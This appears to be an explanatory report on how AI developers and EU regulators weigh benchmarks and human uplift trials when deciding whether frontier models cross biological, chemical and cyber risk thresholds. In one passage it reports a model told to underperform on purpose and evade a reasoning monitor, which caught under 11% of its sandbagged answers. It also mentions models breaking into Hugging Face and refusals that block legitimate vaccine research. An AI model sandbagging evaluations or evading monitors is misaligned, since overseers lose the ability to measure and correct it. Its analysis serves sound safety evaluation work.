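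Ruling out a capability in one model also doesn't rule it out in later models. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* reports that later models beat the experts on Cloning Scenarios without any tools. In July 2025, Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* reported that OpenAI was treating a new model as "High" capability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had predicted that developers would eventually have to argue that a dangerous ability will not lead to unacceptable harm, rather than that their models lack it.

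Testers can also rule out a capability by checking whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model they have already evaluated, as Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes. This works only if the earlier evaluation was right, and one benchmark isn't enough. The creator of BioLP-bench, a test of laboratory protocols, pointed out in reply to Righetti that an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored 48% and 53% on ProtocolQA but 7% and 17% on BioLP-bench.

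### What would rule a capability in

Passing an easy test proves little, because many models below the threshold pass it too. In McCaslin and colleagues' invented example of a developer's report, a score below 60% on a troubleshooting test is strong evidence against the dangerous ability, but a score of 60% or more is only minor evidence for it and calls for further testing. Epoch AI similarly regards poor biology scores as reassuring and good ones as "highly ambiguous".

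To rule a capability in, testers need a test that models below the threshold almost never pass, so harder questions help. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory, a method that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. Many questions were no longer informative, but some hard ones still were, and recent models had improved mostly on those. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* proposes tasks that are too hard for experts but whose answers people can check, such as predicting the result of an original experiment. Success would show great scientific ability, though a novice might still be unable to use it.

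A demonstrated success is stronger evidence than a failure. If an agent repeatedly breaks into a realistic network, or if novices with the model complete a whole procedure that novices without it can't, the remaining doubt is mostly about how closely the test resembles the real task. Kaur adds that one reproducible success shows the ability exists, whereas no number of failures proves that every method would fail.

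Developers can also decide, before they see the data, what results would rule a capability in. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a desk trial at Amazon with 527 non-experts. Some planned an attack with a pre-release model from the start, and others used it to revise a plan they had written without it. Amazon counted uplift as material only if some measure of plan quality improved in both situations, by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10% of the scale. Expert reviewers rated between 19% and 69% of the AI-assisted plans as expert-level, depending on the type of weapon, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift.

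This rule makes false alarms rare but real gains easier to miss. If each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64% of the time. A real attacker would benefit from either kind of help. Amazon also applied a Bonferroni correction, which makes the significance test stricter as the number of comparisons grows. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such corrections can hide real risks and want researchers to report the uncorrected results too.

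### How far one result should move an estimate

Two probabilities describe how well a test separates models over a threshold from models under it. *Sensitivity* is the probability of a positive result if the model is over the threshold. *Specificity* is the probability of a negative result if it is under. Together they give the *likelihood ratio*:

likelihood ratio = (probability of the result if the model is over the threshold) ÷ (probability of the same result if it is under)

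odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

Suppose a developer thinks, before any testing, that its model has a 30% chance of being over the threshold. This estimate is the *prior*. The developer uses an easy benchmark that 98% of models over the threshold pass, but so do 60% of models under the threshold. The benchmark's sensitivity is therefore 98%, and its specificity is only 40%.

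Out of 1,000 models like this one, 300 would be over the threshold, and 294 of those would pass. Of the 700 under it, 420 would pass. A model that passes therefore has a 41% chance of being over the threshold (294 out of 714), and a model that fails has a 2% chance (6 out of 286). The likelihood ratio is 1.6 for a pass and 0.05 for a fail, so a fail changes the estimate far more than a pass does.

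Suppose the model passes, and the developer then runs a human uplift trial with 50% power and a 5% chance of a false positive. A null result has a 50% probability if the model is over the threshold and a 95% probability if it is under:

0.70 (odds after the pass) × 0.50 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.37, which is a probability of 27%

After the null result, the developer's estimate is 30%, little changed from before the trial. If the trial had had 90% power, the same result would have lowered the estimate to 7%. The Boston laboratory trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so by this reasoning its null result should reduce the odds that AI had such an effect by only about a third.

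High sensitivity isn't enough by itself to rule out a capability. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a testing procedure elicits harmful behaviour from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so a single failure to elicit it cuts the odds that a model is dangerous to a ninth of what they were. If the procedure instead elicits it from 85% of safe models, a failure cuts the odds only to two-thirds.

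The answer also depends on the prior, which nobody can measure directly.

| Prior | Fails benchmark | Passes benchmark | Passes, then null trial (50% power) | Passes, then null trial (90% power) | Passes, then positive trial (90% power) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 15% | 9% | 2% | 77% |
| 30% | 2% | 41% | 27% | 7% | 93% |
| 60% | 7% | 71% | 56% | 21% | 98% |

Two people can therefore accept the same results and still disagree about the danger. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* recommends using plausible ranges, because no one can estimate precisely enough to justify a single number. Someone who thinks the prior lies between 10% and 60% would report 2% to 21% after a pass on the benchmark and a null result from the stronger trial.

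Multiplying the likelihood ratios assumes that the benchmark and the trial make their errors independently. Among models over the threshold, those that pass the benchmark must be no more likely than the rest to show uplift in the trial, and the same must be true among models under it. This fails when a desk trial uses the benchmark's own questions. A model that passed because the questions were flawed will probably help participants pass them too. If that raised the chance of a false positive from 5% to 40%, a positive result in the stronger trial would leave the estimate at 61% instead of 93%.

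The same mistake can make a model look too safe. If it fails two benchmarks like the one in the example, multiplying the likelihood ratios lowers a 30% prior to about 0.1%. But if it failed both because it refused to answer, the second failure adds no evidence, and the estimate should stay at 2%, where it was after the first.

### "Not significant" and "no effect"

Sorting trials into positive and null, as these calculations do, discards information because a result that is not statistically significant may be as compatible with a large effect as with none. SecureBio warns that readers may take a trial to show "no risk" when its design could not have detected the risk.

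Vaccaro and colleagues recommend *equivalence testing* instead. Before the trial, researchers set the smallest effect that would be harmful. Afterwards, they conclude that the model's effect is smaller than this only if the upper limit of the confidence interval is below it. The table applies this test to four invented trials, with a doubling of the success rate as the smallest harmful effect.

| Risk ratio (95% interval) | Significant? | Conclusion |
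|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (0.4 to 3.0) | No | A doubling remains possible |
| 1.1 (0.8 to 1.5) | No | The trial rules out a doubling |
| 1.4 (1.1 to 1.8) | Yes | AI helps, but by less than a doubling |
| 4.0 (2.4 to 6.7) | Yes | AI at least doubles the success rate |

By this standard, the Boston trial, with an upper limit of 2.6, rules out a fivefold gain on its core tasks but not a doubling.

A developer that needs only a non-significant result has a reason to keep its trials small, because small trials are more likely to produce one. Equivalence testing removes this incentive, because a small trial is usually inconclusive. Suppose a model gives no help and researchers run a trial with 75 people per arm. If 20% of people succeed without AI, the trial has about a 68% chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate. If only 5% succeed, the chance is about 25%, and raising it to 90% would take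 roughly 680 people per arm.

Researchers have to decide before a trial how large an effect would count as harmful. Otherwise, they could choose a figure just above the upper limit they happened to get. The threshold also has to be one that a result could reach. Epoch AI questioned a trial of Claude Opus 4 in which people with only the internet averaged 25%, and Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times that score. If scores could not go above 100%, the largest possible ratio was four. Anthropic had not stated the range of possible scores, so readers could not tell whether any result could have reached the threshold.

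When a test finds no harmful answers, the rule of three gives an upper limit on their true rate. Kaur calculates that a model with no harmful answers to 520 prompts could still have a true rate as high as 0.57%. The limit is higher if many of the prompts are variations on each other, because similar prompts provide less independent evidence.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

A probability doesn't settle what to do. SecureBio considers wrongly ruling out a biological danger much more costly than a false alarm. Suppose it is 20 times as bad, and *p* is the probability that the model is over the threshold. Leaving out the safeguards has an expected cost of 20 × *p*, and adding them has an expected cost of 1 × (1 − *p*). Safeguards are warranted when

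20 × *p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 1/21, or about 4.8%

Kaur's general rule is that if a miss is L times as bad as a false alarm, a developer should release a model without extra safeguards only when the odds that it is dangerous are at most 1 to L.

With a prior of 30%, a model that fails the benchmark has a 2% chance of being over the threshold, so it doesn't need safeguards. A model that passes and then gets a null result in a trial with 90% power has a 7% chance, so it needs safeguards even though it is probably harmless. The trial would need about 93% power for a null result to change that decision. Epoch AI reasoned similarly about Anthropic's precautions for Claude Opus 4. It found no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but thought the precautions were largely justified because nobody could rule this out.

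Critics can reply that this reasoning would let anyone justify restricting almost any model by describing a terrible enough harm. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off falls to about 1%, and even a model that fails the benchmark needs safeguards. There is then no reason to run the benchmark, because the result can't change the decision.

The objection is a good one against an arbitrary cost ratio, but it is weaker when the ratio compares the cost of a particular measure with the harm it would prevent. If safeguards would stop only half of the harm, the ratio falls from 20 to 10 and the cut-off rises to 9%, so the model with a 7% chance no longer needs them. Expensive measures also need stronger evidence. If withholding a model altogether costs ten times as much as adding safeguards and would prevent all of the harm, withholding is warranted only if the chance is above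 33%.

False alarms do cause harm. At the 4.8% cut-off, 20 harmless models get safeguards for every dangerous one, and safeguards can block legitimate work. A scientist developing a vaccine might need answers to questions like the human-pathogen questions that Opus 4 nearly always refused. The harm may be greater for an open-weight model. Users can remove its safeguards, so a developer that takes the alarm seriously may not release it at all, and researchers who need to run or study their own copy would then be unable to.

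Kelly and colleagues add that overestimating what AI can do may erode trust. Repeated false alarms could also make a company less willing to act on a real one. But Kelly and colleagues see dangers in underestimating AI too, including complacency and too little investment in safety.

No test can determine the acceptable level of risk, which Goemans and colleagues treat as a value judgement that must take a model's benefits into account. Kaur wants developers to make that judgement visible by publishing the cost ratio and prior they used alongside each null result, so that others can see whether a decision came from the evidence or the assumptions.

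## How developers decide whether a threshold is crossed

Developers describe a capability threshold in words, collect evidence about a new model, and leave a few senior people to judge whether the model has crossed it. They rarely publish how likely they thought a crossing was before seeing the evidence, or how bad they consider a missed crossing relative to a false alarm.

### What the thresholds say

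The table paraphrases the thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), those that OpenAI applied to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and those in Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025.

| | Known biological or chemical weapons | New biological or chemical weapons | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to get and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Can replace the rare expertise that is now the main barrier to developing such a weapon | No threshold |
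| **OpenAI** | *High:* gives novices meaningful help to create a known severe threat | *Critical:* helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without people | *High:* automates attacks, or the search for exploitable flaws, enough to remove limits on their scale. *Critical:* finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without people, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
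| **Google DeepMind** | Gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add to expected harm on a severe scale | No separate threshold | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add to expected harm on a severe scale |

Anthropic's second threshold concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. A model crosses the threshold if such a team could use it to design and deploy a weapon as damaging as COVID-19 when, with only the best AI models of 2023, the team would have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

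Anthropic restricts cyber help, although its policy sets no threshold of cyber ability at which such measures become compulsory. When filters on its Fable 5 model detect cyber work, Anthropic hands the request to the weaker Opus 4.8.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattack as vague and points out that models might greatly boost human attackers before automating anything. A model that made every skilled attacker twice as productive could arguably stay below the threshold.

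Neither company ties a threshold to a fixed list of tests. Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance in October 2024 because it said they could miss new risks or signal danger too early, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. It instead began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic writes that it can't give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations it will use to decide.

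At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's scaling policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must approve the decision only if it depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the same risk anyway. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides.

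Outsiders can't easily tell how much expert staff influence these decisions. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained.

### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

When Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed it not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make a weapon, the policy required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which include filters on dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model.

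The evidence in Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) was mixed. It came from question sets, longer virology tasks, an attempt to get past the checks on DNA orders, expert testing and a desk trial. The model beat the expert baseline on the Virology Capabilities Test. Participants in the desk trial planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored about 25%, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as much, or roughly 63%.

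Anthropic had set two cut-offs for significant additional risk, a "total uplift" of five times and a "raw uplift" of 0.8. It did not explain how they were related. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, suggested this formula for the second:

raw uplift = (score with the model − score without it) ÷ score with the model

On this reading, the two cut-offs are the same, because a fivefold gain equals 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The trial's 2.5-fold gain equals 1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6, well short of 0.8. But if the maximum score was 100%, no result could have reached either cut-off.

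Anthropic said it used a probabilistic model to estimate how a gain in the trial would translate into real uplift. More charitably, then, "total uplift" may have meant the estimated gain over a whole weapons project, which could be larger than the gain in the trial score. Readers would need the details of that model to check this.

If the fivefold figure applied directly to the trial scores, Anthropic could have used the trial to argue that the model was below the threshold. It activated ASL-3 anyway, as a "precautionary and provisional" step, because it could not clearly rule out the risk, which it had done for every earlier model. The policy requires an affirmative case for safety, and a result below the cut-off for significant risk is not such a case. A 2.5-fold gain in planning is also poor evidence that a model is far from the threshold.

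Anthropic's decision shows that a positive trial can matter even when its result falls short of the trial's own cut-off, but it doesn't show how much this trial mattered. Anthropic cited continued improvements in the model's knowledge and capabilities, which the question sets also measured. Epoch AI described the decision process as rather opaque.

### Epoch AI's audit

The month after the release, Epoch AI examined the biology evaluations that eight AI companies had published. It counted only automatically graded tests with fixed answers as benchmarks.

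| Developer and model | Benchmarks | All biology evaluations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 4 | 10 | 40% |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 5 | 80% |

The percentages are based on very few tests. If Epoch AI had classified one of OpenAI's tests differently, OpenAI's percentage would have changed by 25 points. The percentages also don't show how much weight each company gave each test.

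Anthropic was the only company that explicitly claimed to have run an uplift trial on its current leading model, and the only one that gave specific risk cut-offs for its evaluations. Meta said it had tested Llama 4 but gave almost no detail. xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not said whether they had run any biology evaluations on their models. Anthropic's cut-offs drew detailed criticism partly because it had published them.

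Epoch AI found the evidence of danger weak because the published benchmarks were mostly saturated and the companies described their other tests too briefly for anyone to judge them. The tests also didn't measure hands-on skill and hardly addressed access to a laboratory, the two obstacles that sceptics emphasised most.

Epoch AI concluded that Anthropic's safeguards were still largely justified. That verdict is sensible for a precaution, but it would have been too generous if Anthropic had claimed to show that the model was over the threshold. Epoch AI suggested running more thorough studies at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, because a laboratory trial for every release might cost too much.

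Because companies have an incentive to test or report too little, Epoch AI thought readers might reasonably trust outside tests more. But these tests were less frequent, and the testers often had no access to a model before its release.

### ChatGPT agent and OpenAI's two kinds of test

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It was the first product OpenAI had classed as High for biological risk (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI did not claim to have shown that the product could help a novice make a weapon. The following month, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same classification and again wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could do this.

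The Boston laboratory trial was under way when OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent, and its results came out seven months later. If OpenAI had waited for the results, it would have had to delay the product or release it without knowing which safeguards it needed.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with this problem by using two kinds of test. "Scalable evaluations" are automated tests that the company can run often. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed the capability threshold. "Deep dives" are slower studies, such as expert testing or laboratory trials, that check the results of the automated tests.

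In biology, the automated tests now determine the classification, and the deep dives may change it later. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra gives the results of four question sets about laboratory work. Models refuse many such questions, so OpenAI also calculates an upper limit on the score by counting every refusal as correct.

| Question set | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
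|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The threshold for tacit knowledge is the score of the experts' consensus answers. Each of the other three thresholds is roughly the score needed to beat 80% of the experts who took the test.

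OpenAI says Astra passed three of the four thresholds, but it passed the one for tacit knowledge only because refusals counted as correct. That set has 60 questions, so Astra's scores with and without refusals counted as correct imply it answered 38 correctly and refused 16. It got about 86% of its 44 answers right, which suggests it would also have passed if it had answered every question, unless the ones it refused were harder.

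OpenAI is considering retiring two of the three tests that Astra passed, because models may have saturated them. ProtocolQA, which Astra failed, covers commonly published procedures, so the failure is hard to reconcile with expert-level performance on the other tests. OpenAI concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat Astra as High, but added that wet-lab trials "may ultimately change this conclusion".

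### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels". It sets an alert threshold below each level for its automated early-warning tests. A model should trigger the alert before it reaches the level, so that the company has time to test further and prepare safeguards.

In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for cyberattack. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level but that a later version might within months, and it sped up its work on safeguards.

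When a score was ambiguous, Anthropic and OpenAI had to treat the model as either over or under the threshold. An alert lets Google DeepMind respond to a high benchmark score without saying that the model is dangerous. But an alert protects people only if further testing follows quickly, and a company that doesn't want to add safeguards could stay at the alert stage through several releases.

The timing of the tests also matters. Epoch AI noted that under its earlier framework, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate models whenever effective computing power grew sixfold and after every three months of further training. The updated framework that Epoch AI read still called for regular evaluation but seemed to omit these figures. Without a fixed interval, outsiders can't tell whether the alert threshold is low enough to catch a model before it reaches the critical level.

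### Decisions about new weapons

By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had largely settled whether their models could help with known weapons, and the difficult decisions were about new ones. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classed all three GPT-5.6 models as High for both biology and cyberattack. In August, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) covered Anthropic's latest Risk Report, in which the company treats its models as having crossed the lower weapons threshold but not the higher one.

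Anthropic still uses human trials in those decisions. For Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected partners in April 2026, it reported expert testing, automated tests and two uplift trials. People with the model did better in both trials. One was the planning trial with PhD-level biologists. In the other, people with the model averaged 4.3 critical errors in a virology protocol, compared with 11.6 for people with only the internet.

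Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed the higher threshold. Experts found that it overcomplicated plans and was bad at telling feasible ideas from infeasible ones. On an automated task of predicting what biological sequences do, its average result was above the 75th percentile of leading US specialists but did not consistently match the 90th, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the report. A trial showing that a model helps biologists doesn't by itself show that the model can replace a rare specialist.

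When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, it concluded that the model was below the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before and said that the model without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. It later placed Claude Opus 5 below the threshold too, and chose that model's safeguards partly because it judged that Opus 5 posed no more biological or chemical risk than Mythos 5. If the judgement about Mythos 5 was wrong, the one about Opus 5 may be wrong as well.

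Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for that decision, notes that the decision depended heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test for the higher threshold that MCNAIR could find dated from May. Anthropic therefore still relies heavily on people's judgements and performance at the threshold where the answer is in doubt.

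OpenAI relies more on automated tests. To decide whether GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in biology, OpenAI used four prediction tasks whose answers come mostly from unpublished experiments. For example, the model had to predict how well bat coronaviruses would enter cells with receptors from different mammals. Astra scored below the indicative threshold on all four tasks, so OpenAI ruled out the Critical level.

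This rule-out is weaker than four clear failures might suggest. OpenAI admits that the thresholds were hard to set. For three of them, it relied on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. The tasks also measure narrow skills, and a model might help an expert design a weapon in ways that don't depend on those skills.

The tests also measure a model's capability only if the model is trying. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on WMDP questions and avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect deliberate underperformance by the model. The report contains no evidence that Astra held back on the biology tasks. A version without refusal training scored about the same on three of them, so refusals don't explain the low scores.

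### Mixed evidence about GPT-6 Astra and cyberattack

OpenAI's decision about cyberattack capabilities followed the same course as Anthropic's on Opus 4, but had much greater consequences. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after a few days of testing it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring all of the model's activity as an agent.

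OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work required. OpenAI took these precautions partly because of the doubt about Astra and partly in response to the July break-in at Hugging Face by other models.

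By 3 September OpenAI had concluded that the capability was present, after earlier being unable to rule it out. The evidence came from automated benchmarks and from tests in which experts watched the agent but gave it no advice. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then realised that this version lacked some protections, so they asked for an attack on the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

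However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in one of its tests. Astra scored 100% on the public benchmark ExploitBench, but OpenAI thinks the model may have memorized some of the flaws during training.

The Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems. OpenAI could have argued that one browser and one operating system are not many, but it accepted the higher classification and released the model with stronger safeguards. The decision did not rely on a human uplift trial, which makes sense because the threshold concerns what a model can do without people.

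### Has a null trial loosened a safeguard?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have weakened its biological safeguards because a trial found no significant uplift. Seven months after the Boston results came out, OpenAI still classed its newest model as High. In its report, OpenAI mentions earlier wet-lab trials as part of the evidence but doesn't say how much weight it gave them.

In its policy, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections. Even if a large, well-run trial found no uplift, the company would have to change the policy before it could weaken them.

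The companies have good reasons not to relax the safeguards on the present evidence. The Boston trial could not rule out a doubling of the success rate, and it tested models that both companies have since replaced. A null result from a larger trial with current models would be a stronger reason to relax them. If the companies kept every safeguard after such a result, they would in effect be counting trial results only when they support more caution.

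Null results seem to matter more before a company has built safeguards. Reflection AI relied on a trial of 20 novices to conclude that Beam gives novices no material uplift. That trial was much weaker evidence than the Boston trial, but it supported a more consequential conclusion.

A threshold decision also reduces risk only if the company applies the required safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* cites the August 2026 Risk Report as showing that the filters did not run on these chats from May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3, until April 2026.

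### Can developers pick the convenient evidence?

Critics say that words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" let a company decide first and then choose the test that supports that decision. OpenAI's 2024 conclusion about o1-preview fits this description fairly well, since none of its three multiple-choice tests clearly supported the conclusion.

The decisions since then are harder to explain this way. Anthropic could have relied on the trial cut-off for Opus 4, and OpenAI could have reported Astra's biology scores without adjusting for refusals. Both companies instead chose the interpretation that required more safeguards. The decision about Astra's cyber capabilities is the strongest counterexample because it delayed OpenAI's most important work.

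The criticism is stronger at the higher biology threshold, where the burden of proof seems to have changed. For Opus 4, Anthropic treated the threshold as crossed because it could not clearly rule the danger out. For Mythos 5, it treated the threshold as not crossed even though the judgement was much less clear than before. gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement therefore bias decisions towards "not crossed", and suggests adding intermediate warning levels, which would be similar to Google DeepMind's alerts.

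Anthropic has also changed the wording of its threshold. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially uplift the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Anthropic (2026) revised this in May, shortly before releasing Mythos 5, and said that the new version "better" tracks the threat that concerns it. The new wording sets a higher bar, because the model must replace a world-leading specialist. Mythos 5 might well have crossed the earlier threshold, since Anthropic says it could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers.

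That reason is plausible, because almost any good research tool gives a well-funded laboratory some uplift, and the older wording could have covered models that add little danger. The timing still looks bad, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have made the same change if no model had been close to the old threshold.

Anthropic's best reply is that the label now makes less practical difference. According to gentic.news, Anthropic introduced protections against both kinds of weapon even though it judged Mythos 5 to have crossed only the lower threshold. The remaining difference is in security. For models over the higher threshold, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry be able to resist routine operations by the most capable state hackers, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard alone.

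This separation between plans and recommendations dates from February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now argues that if careful companies pause alone, the least careful will set the pace. The change probably makes it easier for Anthropic to admit that a model has crossed a threshold, because doing so no longer threatens to stop the company's work, but the admission also obliges the company to do less.

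More precise thresholds would solve only part of the problem. A company could promise to act if a model scored above 50% on a named test, but the test might saturate within months or turn out to contain errors. A commitment to a procedure would probably remain useful for longer. Before each decision, a company could publish which evidence it will consider, how large an effect would matter, and what it will do if the test results conflict. OpenAI's indicative thresholds provide some of this information, although its report on Astra contains no rule for combining four scores into one decision.

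Independent review would also make it harder to choose evidence selectively. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at any time but had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic says that, ideally, third parties would decide whether a developer's safety argument is good enough.

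## What regulators ask for as evidence

Developers still decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, but governments increasingly ask to see the evidence. No published rule in the EU, the United States or the UK settles which result prevails when a benchmark and a human uplift trial conflict. The rules differ more in who has to prove what than in how they treat such conflicts.

### The EU's Code of Practice

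The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code but Meta has not, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code on severe risks, requires developers to evaluate a model before they put it on the market. Its examples of suitable methods include question sets, benchmarks, human uplift studies, simulations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The list is unranked and joined by "and/or", so a developer can comply without a human trial if its other methods suit the model and the risk, although it must do some open-ended testing.

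Every test in the full assessment must have internal validity (the result is accurate in the test setting), external validity (the result is a good guide to what happens elsewhere) and reproducibility. A developer can support internal validity with a large enough sample, adequate statistical power, and precautions that keep test questions out of the training data. The code sets no minimum for sample size or power, so a developer and the regulator could disagree about whether a small trial that found no significant effect counts as evidence.

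The standard for elicitation is more concrete. Testers must match the skill of the attackers they are worried about, give the model the tools its users will have, and reduce the risk that it deliberately underperforms. They also need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with this standard. These practices include giving a model five attempts at a biology task instead of one.

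The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. That is enough for benchmarks and many agent-only tests, but in the Boston laboratory trial, the sessions alone took about twice as long.

Under the code, a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable by defining measurable levels of capability and adding a safety margin. The margin must allow for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model, safeguards that fail, and errors in similar past assessments. A developer whose benchmarks gave misleading results for earlier models should therefore leave a wider margin. But the code doesn't specify how wide, and a developer with a high benchmark score and a trial that found no significant uplift could argue that the trial justifies a narrower one. That argument is weaker if the trial was small, because the code's preamble favours caution when scientific data are too poor for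 a complete assessment.

The closest thing to a rule on conflicting evidence applies after release. A developer must update its report to the regulator if new findings seriously undermine its case that the risk is acceptable, for example by showing that its tests predicted real-world results poorly. A trial that revealed unexpected uplift would trigger this duty, but one that found no uplift after a high benchmark score would not, because it would strengthen the developer's case.

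### Relying on a similar model

A developer can skip outside evaluation and some later reporting for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the code appeared in July 2025, or have passed a full assessment. The new model must meet three conditions:

- It creates no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on light-weight benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that add no material risk.
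- The developer knows of nothing else that would materially increase the risk.

A company that has run a human uplift trial on one model can use benchmark scores to extend the conclusion to a weaker model without running another trial. This is reasonable as long as the benchmarks aren't saturated.

Even on an unsaturated benchmark, chance can hide a difference between two models. Suppose the reference model would average 60% on tests of this kind and the new model 65%, and each answers 100 questions. If chance affects the two scores independently, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the new model would score no higher than the reference model about 23% of the time. With two such benchmarks and independent errors on each, this would happen on both about 5% of the time. The code requires a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors like these.

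### The burden of proof in the EU

The burden of proof depends on what is in dispute. The AI Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), a provider that disputes this presumption bears the burden of proof and should submit actual or forecast benchmark results. The provider can't use its safeguards as grounds for exemption from the extra duties that apply to the most advanced models.

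A developer that has signed the code must also give the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies releasing a model in detail and states the conditions under which that justification would fail. The developer doesn't need the office's approval to release the model. The report is due by the release date, but a developer acting in good faith can submit it up to 15 business days later if it first provides an interim version. The European Union requires developers of these models who follow neither the code nor a recognised European standard to show that they comply in some other adequate way.

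Before the European Commission can fine a company, it must set out preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In urgent cases, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it keep a model off the market temporarily on the weaker evidence of a *prima facie* finding, meaning that the company appears at first sight to have broken the Act.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to demand information, test models itself, require safeguards, order a company to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. It can request any access that the company's own employees have, including to the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). It can also require the company to switch off logging, so that the company can't track the tests. However, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations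 for providers* (European Commission, 2026) describes technical discussions with companies as the office's first choice.

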